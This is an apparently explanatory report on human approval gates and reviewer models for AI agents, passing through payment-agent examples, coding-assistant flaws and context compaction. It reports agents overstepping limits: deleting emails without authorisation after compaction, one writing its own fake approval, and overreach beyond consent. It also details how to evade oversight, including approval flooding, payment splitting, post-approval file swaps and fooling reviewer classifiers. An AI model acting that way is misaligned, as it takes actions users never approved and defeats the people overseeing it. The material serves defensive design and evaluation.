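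The employee approves the transfer with a passkey, a cryptographic key on the phone. The passkey signs a value that combines the digest, this approval's identifier and a random number that the gateway uses only once. The gateway checks the signature with the matching public key. The agent can't forge the signature because the private key is on the phone.

The agent can now retry the call with the identifier. In one step, the gateway marks the approval as used and runs the action described in its stored copy, never a new version supplied by the agent. Tying an approval to one exact action is called binding.

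Suppose the agent has approval for the £480 payment but resubmits the call with another unpaid invoice from the same plumber, for £840. The supplier, account, amount and invoice all match the company's records, so every DENY line in the payment policy would let it through. The digest is different, though (the digests here are invented):

```
approved:     amount_pence 48000, invoice HP-207   digest 8f3a...c21b
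resubmitted:  amount_pence 84000, invoice HP-211   digest 1d70...5e94
```

The gateway reports a mismatch and nothing runs. Changing only the amount would also change the digest. If the agent resends the original call after the payment has gone through, that fails too, because the approval has already been used.

A company whose own harness stores, displays and runs the call may not need the digest. A random identifier for the stored call can do the same job, provided the agent can't edit the stored copy. The digest and signature become useful when the approval passes through another device, or when someone may later have to prove what the employee approved.

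ASU also lets people approve similar actions in advance. If an employee ticks "allow similar", later actions can change the amount, up to a cap, and the wording of any free text, but not the recipient or account. This permission applies to one tool in one session, expires, and can be used only a set number of times.

The researchers checked the design with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols. It confirmed that an approval can't run twice. It also confirmed that every action that runs has a matching approval, but only under three assumptions:

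- The person decides from the card, not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the phone's owner can register the first passkey.
- The page displays the same action that the phone signs.

When the researchers dropped any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack. The assumption about the page is easy to overlook. A passkey signs the value it receives without displaying it, so the employee relies on the page to show the right payment, and the company has to protect that page as carefully as the gateway.

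### What binding and an honest display achieved

The researchers compared ASU with weaker versions of the same gateway, each lacking some of the properties. Simulated approvers made the decisions in most tests, and language models made them in one. No people took part, so the results don't show how often a person would notice an attack.

In 27,108 scripted trials, a fully compromised agent tried a range of fixed techniques, some of which changed or reused an action after approval. The techniques succeeded every time against an approval that covered a session, and never against ASU. These results are close to what the designs guarantee by definition, so the trials mainly confirm that the code works.

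Binding an approval to an action doesn't help if the person approves the wrong action. The display was tested on 609 pairs from AgentDojo, each combining a user's task with an injected action. The agent claimed to be doing the user's task while it requested the injected action. When the simulated approver read the agent's description, the attack succeeded 54% of the time (95% confidence interval 42% to 65%). With ASU's card, it succeeded 3% of the time (0% to 11%), and all of these successes were actions that the policy allowed without approval.

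The simulated approver in this test compared the card with the correct action perfectly, which the researchers call an upper bound. They also tested an approver that treated the agent's explanation as true whenever it was on screen. With that approver, ASU did no better than the agent's own description, at 54%, but removing the explanation from the card reduced the figure to 5%. Developers should leave the explanation out unless they are sure that people will ignore it.

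For general tasks, showing only the payee and amount, as payment law requires, was less effective than showing the full card. When a simulated approver sometimes overlooked differences, 20% of attacks succeeded with the shorter display and 6% with the full card. The agent described its actions honestly in this comparison, but the shorter display left out details such as the body of an email.

The researchers then had 15 language models from nine companies approve or refuse actions. The cases were 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests designed to look slightly suspicious. Each model judged every case four times in each of three versions: with the agent's description alone, with the trusted card, and with the card but no explanation.

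In one attack, the user asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added another recipient without mentioning it. All 15 models approved this when they read the agent's description but refused it when they saw the card. Across all attacks, the models refused 30% of the time with the description and 98% with the card. Every model improved, and the lowest refusal rate with the card was 90%.

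The 30% doesn't measure how careful the models were, because for three of the eight kinds of attack, the description contained no sign of the problem. No model refused any of those attacks. One attack had exactly the same description as one of the harmless requests. In this experiment, the models usually noticed the problem once they had the right information, and leaving the agent's explanation on the card made almost no difference.

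The card also led the models to refuse 16% of the harmless requests, compared with none when they read the description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test, which used placeholders instead of real message bodies. Some models objected that the agent was about to send a placeholder. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. The flaw had little effect on the share of attacks the card caught, which would still have been 92% if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder had counted as a miss.

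The gateway seems to add little overhead. It added a few milliseconds to each step, not counting network delays or the time a person takes to decide. In tests with simulated approvers, agents completed all 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, with an average of 0.75 approval questions per task.

### What the gateway does not fix

The separate phone made no measurable difference. A version that showed the same card on the agent's own machine, with no phone and no signature, matched ASU in every AgentDojo test and in 137 of 140 combinations of scripted attack and approver. The other three differed because that version had no "allow similar" option.

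The phone may still be useful, because the agent couldn't tamper with its machine's display in any of the experiments. A coding agent that can run commands on a developer's laptop might be able to. The payment assistant has no access to the employee's computer, so a confirmation that the company's own software displays there may be enough, unless the company needs a signed record.

The "allow similar" option reduced the success rate of one attack from 20% to zero for the approver that sometimes overlooked differences, because the permission didn't cover a new recipient. But it raised the rate from 30% to 70% for an approver that often said yes without reading, because one careless yes also covered later actions. A company should probably offer the option only for small, routine payments.

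An agent can still get a harmful request approved by making many of them. In one test, the agent could make up to 30 different harmful requests in a session, and without limits it always got one approved. ASU allows one pending question per session, restricts how often the agent can ask, and locks it out after three refusals. With these limits, the attack still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time.

Limiting the number of requests still leaves a substantial risk. If an approver misses one bad request in five, the chance of missing at least one of three is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. With 30 bad requests, it is over 99%. Locking the agent out after one refusal would reduce the chance to 20%, but would also stop its work whenever the approver refused a request that was an honest mistake.

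Approval also can't stop an action that the policy allows without asking. In one scripted attack, the agent split a large payment into smaller ones that each fell below the approval limit. The attack always worked until the researchers added a rule that counted recent actions together. ASU's default is to ask again after five actions or $200 within ten minutes.

Asking about every action doesn't stop every attack either. In a simulation where each question made the next approval more likely, 35% of attacks succeeded when the gateway asked about every action, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Most of the attacks in that 31% ran without a question. The ranking of policies changed with the assumed level of fatigue, so these figures don't establish which policy is best.

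### Ten agent runtimes

Most developers will use the approval feature of an agent runtime, a software library that runs the model's tool calls, rather than build a gateway like this. The researchers audited ten runtimes. They tested nine and only read the code of the tenth, OpenClaw.

To test binding, they checked whether someone who could resume a paused task, or edit its saved state, could change the action after approval. They didn't count changes by the approver as a failure. They could measure this for eight of the approval features:

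| Approval feature | Does the approved action stay fixed? | Can an approval be used twice? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Yes, after restoring an earlier state |
| AutoGen code approval | Yes | No |
| Model Context Protocol SDK | Yes | Not applicable |
| Google ADK | Only if nobody edits the saved state | Yes, after restoring an earlier state |
| LangGraph | No | Yes, after restoring an earlier state |
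| Agno | No | Yes, after restoring an earlier state |
| Pydantic AI | No | Yes, after restoring an earlier state |
| CrewAI pre-call check | No, though the researchers rate the gap as minor | No |

The researchers were able to test approval flooding in seven runtimes, and none of them limited it within a task. In five of them, a single model turn created 20 pending approvals. The researchers also concluded from the documentation and code that no runtime produces a signed record that an outsider could verify.

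These results describe the features as supplied. A developer can close several of the gaps by keeping the approved call where the agent can't edit it, giving each approval a single-use number, and letting only a trusted service resume the task. The audit left out the commercial coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor. New releases may also change the results, but earlier research had found that actions could change after approval in Agno up to version 3.0.9, and they still could in 3.1.3, the newest version in the audit.

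The researchers also tested designs for how approvals should work. Microsoft's toolkit was the strongest. It rejected changed actions and reused approvals, but allowed 50 pending requests at once. Google's Agent Payments Protocol tied each payment to the payee's unique identifier, but its sample screen showed a name the payee had chosen, so two payees could look the same.

The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets tools send the user a question in a form. In the test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical questions, and both payments ran after the user accepted. The standard already includes an instruction to use a different method for sensitive requests. Across the designs, the successful attacks mostly exploited what the screen showed, so a developer who has tied the approval to the action still needs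 to check the display.

### The dispute over coding assistants

In July 2026, the security company Wiz reported that approval dialogs in several AI coding assistants could name a different file from the one the assistant changed. According to The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026), Amazon, Cursor and Google released fixes, while Anthropic told Wiz that the case was "outside our threat model". Anthropic considered the decision the developer's because the developer had chosen to trust the project folder and then approved the edit.

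Wiz argued that a person can't give informed consent if the dialog is wrong. In its tests, Claude Code sometimes identified the real file in its reasoning, but the dialog still named a different one. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* describes the disagreement as an unsettled design question in the industry about whether a tool should protect its users from a deceptive project or leave that to their judgement.

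Anthropic is right that no dialog can protect a developer from everything in a malicious project, but its argument doesn't work for this approval. Although trusting a folder might reasonably allow edits inside it, it doesn't show that the developer agreed to change a file elsewhere. By the two requirements at the start of this section, the approval covered a different action from the one that ran.

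Anthropic did fix a related fault in February, listed in GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026). If a user had forbidden Claude Code to read a file, the program could still reach it through a link (a file name that leads to another file). There the user had refused access, whereas in the disputed case the user had approved something other than what happened.

In practice, the two sides are closer than the argument suggests. Wiz advises tool makers to find the real file before asking, warn about changes outside the project folder, and write nothing until the user approves. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports that Claude Code versions from 2.1.173 onward find the real file and warn the user. Anthropic says it added the warning in early February, before Wiz contacted the company, and SecurityWeek repeats that claim without confirming it. But ITPro dates the warning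 to around the time Wiz revealed its findings.

A tool should also check the file again when it makes the change. In the ASU experiments, one attack changed where a link led after the person approved the action. It succeeded every time against session-wide approvals and never against ASU.

By July, Augment and Windsurf, which had already been renamed Devin Desktop, had acknowledged Wiz's report but had not released fixes. Release notes for Devin Desktop's pre-release version list a 1 August change that stops its newer agent from writing through links, so an approved edit can't reach an unexpected file (Devin, 2026). Devin removed the older agent on 5 September. Wiz also found that Windsurf wrote changes to disk before showing the buttons to accept or reject them, which the August change doesn't fix.

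Releasebot's *Augment Code Release Notes* (2026) lists tighter workspace and file safeguards in a release from 14 September, but the description is too general to confirm a fix. The Hacker News' July advice not to run Augment on untrusted projects therefore still applies.

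## Letting another model review requests and actions

An accurate approval screen helps only if someone reads it, and people who work with coding agents often approve actions without looking closely. So Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a second model that makes most of these decisions for them.

### How closely people read approval prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts concern routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do object when they have something substantial to read.

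To see what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the dangerous command never ran anything dangerous.

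The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, so adding one of these testers as a second check would have stopped very few more.

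Anthropic sells the product and published the study a week before making auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans, so it has an interest in this result. The design may also have made people look worse than they are, because a tester has little reason to protect a disposable environment. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode rejected in the study, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

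Independent evidence shows a similar but less dramatic pattern. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% said they did this.

People aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to say they often approved something without close review (70%, compared with 43% of the others). The difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general, and they don't measure how many dangerous actions people approved.

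*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a public browser game, an artificial setting in which players approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock. The average player missed about a third of the threats. Players missed 12% of the blatantly destructive commands but 35% of those that went beyond the task, such as reading stored credentials. They also wrongly blocked a routine deletion of old build files 45% of the time.

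About a third of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew to look for them. Threats are rare in ordinary work, which may be one reason Anthropic's testers did so much worse.

People also seem to grow more lenient with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and they left 22% fewer comments on the code in their latest reviews than in their earliest. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months. The agents may have improved, so some of the extra trust could be reasonable. Reviewing code is also slower and more deliberate than answering a permission prompt.

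Many people avoid permission prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Without an automatic reviewer, these users would probably let the agent act with no review.

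### How auto mode decides

By November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Agents built with Anthropic's toolkit still start in manual mode, so the payment assistant's developer would have to turn auto mode on.

File reads and searches skip the classifier because they change nothing, as do edits inside the project folder, because the user can inspect them later through version control. Actions that match a user's narrow allow rules also skip it. Auto mode ignores allow rules that would let arbitrary code run, because the riskiest commands would then go unreviewed. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes to files elsewhere.

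The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it is told to err towards blocking and gives a one-word verdict without reasoning. If it flags the action, it reviews the same input again, reasoning step by step before it decides. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower and more expensive second stage runs only occasionally.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the tools' output. Leaving these out keeps the agent from arguing for its own action and stops instructions hidden in a web page or an invoice from reaching the classifier directly. A separate check scans the tools' output for such instructions and warns the agent about them.

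Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. When it also received prose and tool output, it did worse on cases where an agent had gone beyond its instructions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things the user had plainly requested.

With the chosen combination, the classifier can't tell whether the payment assistant made up an account number that the employee never mentioned or found it in the supplier file.

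Anthropic's instructions tell the classifier to judge an action by what it would do, however it is written. The classifier has to assess the contents of any script the agent writes and then runs, and treat a chain of commands as one action. In principle, this rule addresses the problem that *ToolRosetta* found, because a transfer has the same effect whether the agent writes it as data fields or as a shell command. But a model still has to apply the rule, and nobody appears to have published auto mode's flip rate.

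Under the instructions on consent, only the user's own requests authorise an action, and a question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as a request to fix it. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user takes over the decisions. Anthropic later added a category of hard denials for actions such as sending secrets outside the company. The user can run these actions only by leaving auto mode or running the command personally.

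### What auto mode misses

When Anthropic launched auto mode, it tested the whole process on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff, and the process blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders.

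Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous, and the first two rates apply:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Harmless | 40 | 9,940 | 9,980 |
| Total | 57 | 9,943 | 10,000 |

About 70% of the blocks in this invented example are mistakes, even though the classifier rarely blocks a harmless action. Harmless actions are so much more common than dangerous ones that even a small error rate on them produces most of the blocks. It is therefore important that the agent can recover from a block without stopping.

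The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the overreach cases. In the example, that would mean about 850 false blocks and one miss. Adding the second stage therefore avoids about 800 false blocks but lets through roughly two more dangerous actions. That may be a good trade for a coding agent, but a company whose agent moves large sums might prefer the extra blocks.

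In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. Sometimes it treated a related remark as approval. If a user said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, the classifier would accept this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases it relied on an earlier approval of something similar. Neither is valid under the conditions for consent set out earlier, because neither refers to the action in question. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewriting the instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

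This weakness matters for packed conversations because they are part of the user's message, so the classifier receives all of their text, including lines that look as if the assistant wrote them. Removing the agent's real prose leaves those lines in place. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether auto mode accepts a yes that appears inside a packed conversation, but related remarks have misled it before.

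A reviewer can also score well just because the agent never proposes anything bad. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by testing five defences, including auto mode, on calls that a task didn't need. In one task, an agent had to update a rent payment to a new amount. Auto mode allowed the correct amount and denied two wrong ones, whereas Progent allowed all three, whichever of two models wrote its policy.

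While checking their method, Sharma and colleagues also found that auto mode allowed every call they presented when the instruction to make it came from the user's own input. They don't report how many calls this check included. Anthropic mostly intended this result, since auto mode treats the user as the person entitled to decide. But auto mode therefore gives a company very little protection when a payment rule exists to restrain the employee using it.

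### Harm that the command doesn't show

Auto mode's rule about judging effects works only if the classifier can determine those effects. When the agent writes a script during the session, the script's text appears in a tool call, which the classifier can see. But if the script was already in the project, the agent reads it through a tool result, which the classifier never receives.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this situation with 102 tasks in which a reasonable request led the agent to run a project tool that also deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With auto mode on, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The researchers used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so this isn't the rate for the product as Anthropic ships it, but a better classifier would have lacked the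 same information.

Wu, Chen and colleagues' own system, CAPER, runs each command in a sandbox, an isolated environment, with the network switched off. It records which files changed, what the command tried to contact, and whether it read any credentials. A second model reviews a short report of these effects. If it approves, CAPER keeps the changes; otherwise CAPER restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason. When the researchers replaced auto mode's classifier with CAPER, using the same models, the share of tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, and false blocks on the safe twins fell from 3.9% to 2.0%. On a broader set of 682 coding tasks, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

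In a separate comparison outside Claude Code, they changed only what the approving model could read:

| Evidence given to the approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The dialogue and effects that a model predicted from the code | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The dialogue and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without any approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The approver that read only the dialogue prevented much of this harm, but mainly because it tended to block actions whether or not they were dangerous. Showing the approver predicted effects prevented slightly more harm than showing it observed effects, but didn't reduce false blocks. With a weaker model as the approver, observed effects reduced false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%, so they didn't make up for the model's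 weakness.

People also miss attacks hidden behind familiar names. In Wauters's game, players missed 52.5% of attacks hidden behind an ordinary script name, compared with 28.4% of similar attacks written out in the command. Each script's contents appeared in the agent's log just above the question, so players could have checked what it did.

A trial run is possible only if the system can undo it, which rules out a bank transfer. The payment assistant needs one less, because the payee and amount are already in the transfer tool's fields. A trial run would be more useful for a bulk edit of the supplier file, where one command could change many records. Wu, Chen and colleagues ran each task only once and didn't test CAPER against attackers who knew about it. Such an attacker could write a tool that does nothing harmful in the sandbox but causes damage later.

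### Changes to auto mode since its launch

Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and in response Anthropic gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

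Anthropic had seen some of those attacks while making the changes. On a separate set that it never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version also missed 12% of that set, the new one missed about 8%, so the improvement seems to extend to new attacks. It may not extend to the consent problem, because Apollo's attacks were deliberately malicious and Anthropic gives no new figure for the 52 cases of ordinary overreach.

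Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged in May and June 2026. A model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, so this doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference.

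### How Codex reviews actions

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies more on its sandbox. It can edit project files and run commands inside the sandbox without review, but it has no network access by default. It has to request permission to do anything outside the sandbox. A feature called Auto-review sends that request to a second agent instead of to the user.

In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer approach after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user was interrupted 3 times instead of 720.

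Codex's reviewer receives more than auto mode's classifier does. *Auto-review*, a page in OpenAI's developer documentation, says the input typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their output. The reviewer can also look things up, though it rarely does. It could therefore trace an account number back to the supplier file, but the agent's explanations and any text injected into a tool result can also reach it. In Anthropic's tests, its own classifier did better with the narrower input. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for Codex.

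In OpenAI's tests from April 2026, Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach. It caught 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. That second rate fell to 90.2% when the test also included deletion and tampering, although OpenAI's researchers often agreed that the missed cases weren't serious.

Auto-review also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. This figure measures convenience more than accuracy, because users approve so many requests out of habit, and some of auto-review's rejections may have been correct.

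Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees, and say that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. The reviewer also doesn't check actions that stay inside the sandbox, such as deleting a source file. Wu, Chen and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because most of the harm in their tests would never have reached its reviewer.

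### The commissioned comparison

Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test both products against prompt injection. The test had 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, each run ten times. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Agent | Without a reviewer | With a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
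| Codex, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The comparison is better evidence about the models than about the reviewers. Attacks almost never succeeded against the Claude models even with permission checks switched off, so auto mode had very few successful attacks to prevent. In Codex, Auto-review mode cut successful attacks by more than two thirds. Some of that reduction may be due to the sandbox, because the unreviewed setting removes the sandbox as well as the review.

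Anthropic acknowledges several limits. The test connected both agents to a browser through Trajectory Labs' own software, which left out the protections in each company's browser extension. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review the week before Anthropic published the results. The attackers had tuned their attacks against an older Claude model, which should normally make the test harder for Claude. Finally, each of the 72 scenarios was run ten times without a successful attack, but by the calculation used earlier for perfect scores, this rules out only failure rates above about 4% on new scenarios.

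### Guard models trained on packed conversations

Auto mode and Auto-review examine proposed actions, while a guard model judges the conversation. Packing had helped harmful requests get past chat models, and Kim adapted it to train guard models.

The method, Defensive M2S, keeps only the user's messages from a conversation. It writes them as a list with hyphens, a numbered list or a piece of Python code, and trains the guard model on the result. Every new conversation then goes through the same conversion before the guard model reads it.

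The main advantage of the packed version is that it uses less training text. To train a guard model to catch trouble at any point in a ten-turn conversation, a developer would normally use the first turn as one example, the first two as another, and so on, for a total of 55 turns of text. The packed version uses the ten user messages only once. For a conversation of n turns, the amount of text grows roughly with n² in the usual method and with n in the packed one.

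On 779 training conversations, Kim counted 15.7 million tokens for the usual method and 169,000 for the packed one, a 93-fold reduction. Nearly half of the larger figure comes from generating assistant replies, so the reduction would be about 50-fold for a developer who already has complete transcripts. In use, the best version cut the text of an average conversation from about 3,200 tokens to 173.

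Kim tested three guard models on 2,037 harmful conversations. The table gives recall, the percentage that each model correctly labelled unsafe. The figures in parentheses are for a version trained on all three layouts at once:

| Guard model | Full conversation | Hyphens | Numbers | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 75.1 | 24.1 (23.5) | 24.5 (24.1) | 17.2 (16.9) |
| Nemotron | 99.0 | 67.6 (40.3) | 87.8 (37.8) | 82.9 (43.2) |
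| Qwen3Guard | 54.9 | 93.8 (31.4) | 33.6 (30.2) | 30.6 (27.2) |

Packing helped in only one of the nine combinations of model and layout. Qwen3Guard's recall rose from 54.9% to 93.8% with hyphens, but fell by more than 20 points with numbers or Python. The other two models did worse with every packed layout than with the full conversation. Training on all three layouts, one possible way to make a guard model less sensitive to format, lowered recall in every case, sometimes by half or more.

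The one success may not be reliable. Kim trained each version three times with different random starting points, and results for Nemotron with hyphens ranged from 42.6% to 90.1%, so chance can make a large difference. The successful Qwen3Guard version used different starting points from all the others, and Kim doesn't explain why. Qwen3Guard's score on full conversations was exactly 54.9% in all three runs, which is odd for models trained separately.

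Kim reports no false-positive rate for the successful version. This is the bigger gap in the evidence, because a guard model that called every conversation unsafe would have perfect recall. The only false-positive figures are for LlamaGuard, which wrongly flagged one or two of 93 harmless conversations (1.1% to 2.2%) in a single run on a smaller set. LlamaGuard caught 98% of the attacks in that set but at most about a quarter in the main test, so its results don't carry over from one set to the other.

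Even a reliable version wouldn't work as a confirmation check, because it discards the assistant's messages. The guard model would receive the employee's "yes" without the question about £480 that came before it. The conversion also doesn't split up a dialogue that an employee sends as one message. The whole dialogue becomes one item in the list, including its imitation questions and answers.

### Adding a reviewer to the payment assistant

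The payment company should keep its coded rules and run them before any reviewing model. The model can look for problems that are hard to write rules for, such as confidential details in a payment note or an invoice that doesn't match what the employee asked for. It should be able to block a payment or refer it to a person, but never to answer the approval question. If the model wrongly concludes that the employee has consented, the company loses an extra safeguard, but the employee still has to approve the transfer.

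If the reviewer needs to know what a person has approved, the harness should supply that from its own records. In Codex, for example, when a user overrides a denial, the harness inserts a marker that covers one retry of that exact action. The reviewer can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

The reviewer's written policy should include examples as well as definitions. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026), adding examples to the rules helped OpenAI's decision model catch 98.1% of violations, up from 87.7%, and cut its false alarms from 3.0% to 1.1%. Microsoft's model caught 96.7%, up from 79.2%, and its false alarms fell from 2.6% to 1.5%. For the payment assistant, one example could be an "I confirm" that arrives before anyone has looked up the amount, with a note that it doesn't approve whatever amount the assistant then finds.

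At thirty payments a week, a reviewer with auto mode's 0.4% false-positive rate would wrongly stop about six payments a year, few enough for someone to look into each one. The employee would still have thirty transfers a week to approve, and after a few months might read them no more carefully than Anthropic's testers did. The reviewer could help by marking payments that look unusual, such as a first payment to a new account, so that the employee knows which to read twice.

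## Keeping permissions intact through summaries, handoffs and long tasks

The history that the harness sends to the model grows with every step, and on a long task it eventually approaches the model's input limit. Many harnesses then use compaction, in which a model summarizes the work so far, the harness drops most of the history, and the agent continues from the summary. Like a packed conversation, compaction puts many turns into one text, but it happens automatically, without an attacker or impatient user.

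Suppose the employee approves the £480 transfer for one Harbour Plumbing invoice in the morning. At noon, the employee tells the payment assistant not to pay the plumber anything else until someone has checked the latest repair. The assistant works through forty more invoices, and the harness compacts the history into a summary. The summary changes "Approved for this invoice" to "Harbour Plumbing: payments approved" and omits the instruction to wait. When the plumber's £840 invoice comes up, nothing in the model's input gives it a reason to stop.

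The broadened approval does little harm if the harness has an ask rule and lets each approval work only once, because neither safeguard depends on the summary. Losing the instruction to wait is more dangerous, because the employee gave it in conversation and no code enforces it. The only remaining protection is that the employee may remember it when the approval screen appears.

### An instruction that disappeared

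In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, posted that her assistant, an open-source agent called OpenClaw, had started deleting her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. The agent had reportedly just compacted its history. Wang, Zhang and colleagues set up a similar situation as an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026).

The researchers asked an agent based on gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, to go through 460 emails and suggest deletions, but not to act until told to. The agent had a working delete tool, and no separate check blocked its use. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it into a summary. The researchers collected 20 such runs and continued each five times from its summary. The messages after compaction asked the agent to carry on but never authorised a deletion.

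The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 continuations. Only 5 of the 20 summaries still contained the instruction to wait. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 continuations (37%) from summaries without the instruction, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) from summaries with it. These percentages are less certain than a sample of 100 would suggest, because all the continuations came from the same 20 summaries.

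Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of failures from 30 to 13. In one of the remaining failures, the agent wrote its own statement resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. An ask rule on the delete tool would have caught all of these calls.

### Which limits survive compaction

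To measure the loss more broadly, Wang, Zhang and colleagues wrote 15 standing instructions, such as a ban on sending emails on the user's behalf. They inserted these one at a time into long histories of tool use, online research and chat. After compaction, another model judged whether the summary still contained the instruction. On average, 17% of the instructions survived. The table gives some of the results for instructions at the start of a history:

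| Model and prompt for the summary | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, general prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompt with a section for constraints | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, general prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompt with a section for constraints | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The general prompt comes from Anthropic's documentation, and OpenClaw uses the other one. GPT-5.4-mini summarised histories about twice as long, so the two models' results aren't directly comparable.

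The chat figures are probably worse than a company would see, because the researchers made each chat history by joining more than a hundred separate conversations. But they also tested 126 constraints that people had written into real reports of software problems, and none of the six methods they tried on these kept more than 28.6% of them.

Summaries stayed at a few hundred tokens whether the history was 10,000 or 100,000 tokens long, which may be why instructions survived better in short histories. With the constraints section in its prompt, gpt-oss-120b also kept more instructions from later in a tool-use history (36% from the start, 57% from the middle and 80% from the end). In one comparison, calling an instruction important raised the share kept from 24% to 38%. Repeating an instruction also helped, but the benefit levelled off at around 30 repetitions, which is more than a company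 can expect from its employees.

The loss also changed what agents did. In a test with six of the instructions, an agent with tools complied 73% of the time when it had its full history and 32% after compaction. Agents that had never received the instruction complied 28% of the time, so compaction removed nearly all of the instruction's effect. When the researchers put the instruction back after the summary, compliance rose to 99.7%.

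Asking for a better summary helped only partly. The researchers added a sentence asking for every user constraint, with its conditions, to the general prompt. On the chat histories, this raised the share of instructions that survived from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B.

### Permissions that nobody gave

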